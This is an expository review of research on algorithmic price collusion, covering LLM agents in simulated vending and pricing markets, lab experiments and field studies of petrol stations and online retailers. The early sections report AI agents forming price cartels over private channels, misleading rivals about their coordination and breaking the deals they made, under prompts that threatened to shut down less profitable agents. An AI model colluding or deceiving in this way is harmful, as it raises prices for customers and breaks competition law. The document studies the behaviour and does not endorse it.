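Cahyono replaced one agent by wiping its memory. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer always followed the rule, while the remaining agent still accepted between 56 and 99 percent of the work, depending on the model. When the reward continued, collusion returned within five rounds in 13 of 15 runs with Gemini, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. Unlike re-matched Q-learners, these language models had adopted behavior that didn't depend on who their partner was.

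A small pricing pilot gave a different result. Cahyono ran five markets, each with two GPT-6-Luna agents, and three of the markets settled at high prices. In those three, both firms stayed in a band around the monopoly price for all 30 further periods when neither was replaced, but for only 9 of the 30 when one was. Replacing a firm ended the coordination, but customers paid more. The newcomers opened near the maximum price mentioned in their instructions, which was well above the monopoly level.

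### Agents that can send messages

Business simulations often let agents message each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

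Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in simulated businesses, has reported many such agreements. In its Vending-Bench Arena, models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and can email each other. Inc. reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel there and told another rival that it was coordinating with GPT-5.2. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose collusion in the Arena. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

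Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8, and a larger share of them were about coordination. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to coordinate. In one example from Andon Labs' earlier post, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, it called raising prices together with a rival "probably against the rules". The company thinks the model was more worried about consequences than about ethics.

The instructions may encourage this behaviour. *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's work for Anthropic, quotes an Arena prompt that included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents. Nobody told the agents to form a cartel, but they had a strong reason to raise profits and an easy way to make a deal.

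None of these agreements is evidence of tacit collusion, which by definition happens without an agreement or communication. Tacit collusion is hard because each firm has to work out from prices alone what its rivals will accept and how they will react, while firms that email each other can ask directly. Such messages are also the kind of overt communication that US courts look for. The same applies to *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a forum post in which agents used a chat channel to propose minimum asking prices to other sellers.

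Language models sometimes break their pricing agreements, so an agreement is not enough to show that prices stayed high. In July 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 against each other, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to a blog post by Reece (2026) that quotes TechCrunch, the models paid $1.50 for a drink and agreed to charge at least $2.15, but Sol immediately charged $2.14. If every customer bought the cheapest drink, Sol would make $0.64 on every sale instead of $0.65 on a third of them. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also broke truces.

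A second version of Anthropic's experiment, without direct communication, comes closer to testing tacit collusion. The agents could see each other's prices on a public board and matched them to the cent. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but does not give the competitive price or the number of runs. Sellers with identical costs may charge identical prices even when they compete, and Anthropic notes that copies of one model tend to make the same choices.

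Matching prices are weak evidence of tacit collusion, as an auction pilot by Cahyono shows. Five sellers asked the same price in every round, and even after Cahyono wiped their memories, they read the public record of trades and matched the last price. In four of the five sessions, that price was between $86.68 and $90.50, and the competitive price was $90. Anthropic would need to show that the matched price in its own game was above the competitive level and that undercutting it was unprofitable to establish tacit collusion there.

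## Evidence from human players and real markets

The simulations compare programs' prices with the Nash price, but people in laboratory markets also keep prices above that level without any agreement. If human managers would charge just as much, letting a program set prices does customers no extra harm. Some researchers have tested this by putting people and programs in the same market, and others have compared prices before and after real firms adopted pricing software.

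### People and trained programs in the same market

In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) studied markets of two or three firms run by people, Q-learning programs or both. The firms sell identical products, which cost nothing to make, to 60 simulated customers. Each customer buys one unit from the cheapest firm if the price is at most 4. Firms choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The monopoly price is 4, and Werner uses 1 as the Nash price.

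The 313 participants took part online in 2021. Those who set prices played three matches against different opponents. A match had a 5 percent chance of ending after each round, which corresponds to a discount factor δ of 0.95. The programs had trained against each other beforehand and played people with frozen policies. The table shows average market prices over all three matches, or after training where only programs competed:

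| Firms in the market | Average price | CI |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 | 0.49 |
| One person, one program | 2.61 | 0.54 |
| Two programs | 3.97 | 0.99 |
| Three people | 1.86 | 0.29 |
| Two people, one program | 1.32 | 0.11 |
| One person, two programs | 2.48 | 0.49 |
| Three programs | 2.26 | 0.42 |

In markets with two firms, programs charged almost the monopoly price, far more than people did. In markets with three, people's average price rose as they gained experience, from 1.57 in the first match to 2.40 in the third, which was no longer significantly different from the programs' average. Replacing one of two people with a program did not significantly change prices. Replacing one of three seemed to lower them, but the evidence for that is weaker (p = 0.07).

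In the main experiments, the programs that played people used a form of win-stay-lose-shift. They charged 4 if every firm had charged 4 or every firm had charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise charged 1. This rule deters undercutting by a person who faces one program, but not by a person who faces two. Against one program, a person who always charges 4 earns 120 per round. Undercutting at 3 earns 180, but both firms then charge 1 and the person earns 30, so repeating this cycle averages 105. Against two programs, always charging 4 earns the person 80 per round, while the undercutting cycle averages 100.

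Many participants didn't take advantage of this. Werner estimates that 48 percent of people facing two programs always cooperated in the last match, and only 29 percent used the undercutting cycle. Against one program, where cooperation was the better choice, 61 percent cooperated and 29 percent undercut. When two people faced one program, they also had to coordinate with each other, and most ended up charging 1.

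The comparison favours the programs, because Werner selected them for good performance. For each market size, Werner ran 10 million simulations and picked the one with the best score for profit and best responses across all states. The program-only averages in the table come from 1,000 runs with the selected settings. In the two-firm market, those settings imply about 107,000 random visits to each entry in a program's Q-table, compared with at most 450 in the 2020 pricing study. Across all three-firm settings tried, 53 percent of the learned strategies charged the Nash price.

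The two-firm result also supports the claim that programs learn a collusive strategy. Werner reports that deviations were unprofitable in 81 percent of two-program runs and 63 percent of three-program runs at the selected settings.

Algorithms can also advise human sellers instead of replacing them. *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* tested this in a laboratory experiment with three human sellers. An algorithm that recommended a mild punishment strategy lowered prices, while one that recommended an equilibrium strategy widened the range of outcomes to include more collusive ones.

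### When people cooperate more than algorithms

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, using twelve versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In every version, each player earns 25 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 50 and the other 12. The versions differ in the reward for mutual cooperation (32, 40 or 48) and in δ (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95). The researchers recruited 240 people for four versions and used data from earlier experiments for the other eight. They trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learning algorithms on each version.

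At the standard learning settings, with about 20 random visits per table entry, people cooperated more in all twelve versions, significantly so in eight. More exploration changed the result in the games that favour cooperation most. The table shows how often players cooperated in half of the versions:

| δ | Reward | People | Algorithms, 20 visits | Algorithms, 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
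| 0.75 | 32 | 19 percent | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 60 percent | under 1 percent | 0 |
| 0.75 | 48 | 68 percent | 31 percent | 27 percent |
| 0.95 | 32 | 52 percent | 38 percent | 8 percent |
| 0.95 | 40 | 83 percent | 55 percent | 85 percent |
| 0.95 | 48 | 88 percent | 60 percent | 91 percent |

The human figures include early rounds in which people were still learning, while the algorithms' figures were measured after training. Even so, the human figures were much higher when cooperation was risky or the future mattered less. The algorithms' figures are only slightly higher in the last two rows, but the gap grew to 12 to 14 points when the algorithms had a two-period memory.

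Putting the games on a common scale can reconcile this with Werner's finding that two programs charge more than two people. If mutual defection is worth 25 and the best undercut 50, cooperation is worth 40 in Werner's two-firm market and about 45 in the two-price pricing game. With δ at 0.95, both games fall in the range where the amount of exploration determines whether people or algorithms cooperate more. Werner's two-firm programs explored extremely thoroughly, so their high prices fit the pattern.

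People and algorithms also cooperated in different ways. In the games most favourable to cooperation, people mainly used tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The algorithms often learned win-stay-lose-shift or a rule that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two algorithms that use win-shift-lose-shift alternate between both cooperating and both defecting. At a reward of 48 and δ of 0.95, 64 percent of the algorithms learned win-shift-lose-shift at the standard settings.

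Win-shift-lose-shift cannot deter defection. When both players are due to cooperate, one can defect and earn 50 instead of 48. The other player defects in the next round, as it would have done anyway, and the cycle continues. Much of the algorithms' cooperation at the standard settings therefore did not depend on a threat of punishment. With more exploration, win-stay-lose-shift became the most common strategy in the games that favoured cooperation.

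Training partners also affected cooperation. People in laboratory sessions meet a new opponent in each match, so Kasberger and colleagues also trained algorithms in groups of ten and re-matched them throughout. Cooperation then stayed below 10 percent unless δ was 0.95 and the reward was at least 40.

### Margins at German petrol stations

Researchers can observe what people and programs do under known rules in laboratory markets, but outside the laboratory they usually see only prices. The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examined German petrol stations. Since 2013, these stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, so anyone's software can follow a rival's prices. According to trade publications, AI-based pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

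Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021, draft) did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from changes in pricing behaviour. They measured how often a station changed its price each day, how large the changes were and how quickly it responded to a rival, then found the week with the sharpest break in each measure. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 30 percent of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017.

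Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that headquarters helped stations install the software. This method gives misleading results if headquarters changed other parts of its stations' pricing at the same time.

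The draft estimates that adoption raised margins by 9 percent on average. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change, which suggests that better forecasts of demand or costs were not the main reason for the increase. The clearest result comes from areas with two stations, where margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38 percent, if both adopted, compared with areas where neither did. Average margins did not change if only one station adopted.

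*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary of the later version, describes four measures instead of three. The new ones measure how strongly a station's prices respond to crude oil prices and local weather. The share of adopters fell to about 20 percent and the average effect rose to 15 percent, so these figures depend on how the researchers identify adopters. The main pattern held, and the published version extends it to areas with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

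The 2021 draft also reports that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. The researchers interpret the delay as the time it needed to learn tacit collusion. In these areas, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with one of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The higher-priced station also became less likely to undercut the other.

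This quick matching of price cuts is the strongest field evidence of a collusive strategy, because it can make a price cut unprofitable. But a rule written by a person to match price cuts would produce the same response. The delay fits learning better than a fixed rule that takes effect at once, although managers might also have spent the year adjusting the software's settings. A year of hourly pricing has only 8,760 periods, about a hundredth of what the Q-learning simulations typically needed, so the software would have had to learn much faster or start with more knowledge. Clark and Ershov note that developers of such software say it first trains on past prices, sales and costs.

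### Faster sellers and repricing tools

Software can also raise prices just by reacting quickly. Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from five large US online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sunday. When one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fastest made 13 and 34 percent more price changes than usual on the same product over the next three days.

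The retailer that changed prices daily charged about 10 percent more than the fastest retailer for identical products, and those that changed prices weekly charged roughly 30 percent more. Brown and MacKay explain this with a model in which the slower firm knows that its rival will quickly respond to whatever price it sets.

In the baseline pricing game, suppose one firm holds its price for a week while the other's software immediately charges whatever earns the most in response. If the slow firm raises its price, the fast firm raises its own by less. The slow firm does best at about 1.64, and the fast firm responds with about 1.55. They earn roughly 0.237 and 0.295 per period, respectively, compared with 0.2229 each at the Nash price. Both firms gain without either punishing the other, and the fast firm's software doesn't need to learn anything once it has the demand function.

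Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* gives an even simpler example, a program that always undercuts a rival by $3. The rival can't win customers back by cutting its own price, so it has less reason to cut. Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the allergy-drug data and calculated that such differences in technology raised average prices by 5 percent. This estimate relies on a simulation of what the retailers would otherwise have charged, not on a measured price rise.

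Differences in speed do not easily explain the petrol results, because Brown and MacKay's model predicts higher prices when only one firm has the faster software, and Assad and colleagues found no rise in that case. But Brown and MacKay also show that two firms with fast, automatic rules can sustain high prices, even the monopoly price, without a reward-punishment scheme. They therefore consider shared use of such rules a possible explanation for the petrol margins, alongside collusion.

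Repricing tools can also lower prices. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* finds that third-party sellers on Amazon cut their prices by about 17 percent when they began using a repricing tool, and that market prices fell by about 10 percent. Software companies responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent after a seller adopted a resetting strategy.

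Musolff found few markets with price cycles caused by resetting, but predicts that these cycles could become much more common and that the average price over a cycle would equal the monopoly price. Resetting can produce tacit collusion, since it works by getting rivals to react. But the software companies designed it for that purpose, so it is not evidence that programs discover collusion by trial and error.

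### Which software do firms use?

Some firms use reinforcement learning to set prices. Werner cites a report by Alibaba researchers on a pricing system that uses a form of Q-learning, and another report on a Chinese hotel group that sets discounts with reinforcement learning. Werner also cites a survey by Calzolari and Hanspach of repricing tools for online sellers. Suppliers described 27 percent of the tools as self-learning, while 44 percent of suppliers used simpler methods such as fixed rules. These figures are shares of tools or suppliers, not of sellers, and they rely on companies' descriptions of their own software.

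The petrol study has the same problem. Its test for adoption detects a change in pricing behaviour, which a station could also produce by switching to a fast set of fixed rules. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they cannot see which algorithm a station uses or whether competing stations use the same one. They recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software.

If competing stations use the same software, the supplier may be causing the higher margins. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. A common supplier could pass information between competitors or give them pricing rules that work well together. In either case, margins might rise only where every station was a customer. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software companies or petrol brands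 in their study.

Fisher (2025) describes several US lawsuits involving rental housing, hotels and health insurance, in which plaintiffs allege that competitors gave private data to the same pricing company and accepted the prices it recommended. If the allegations are true, the firms coordinated through the company, and its software did not need to learn to collude.

Changes in what firms know can also affect margins. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied a petrol market in which one company lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement. Competition weakened and margins rose. The researchers argue that a firm that cannot track its rivals' prices closely is committed to its own price, so the others have less to fear from it. Anyone studying the effect of pricing software therefore also needs to know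 whether firms' access to data changed.

Field experiments can test how pricing software reacts to a rival's price changes. Bramante (2024) used a purpose-built repricing algorithm on Amazon to study the effects of commercial repricers. A researcher who controls one seller's prices can cut them and measure whether the cut is profitable once rivals' software has responded, much like the impulse-response test in simulations. Researchers would still need to examine the software or its training records to tell whether it learned its response or follows a rule that a person wrote.
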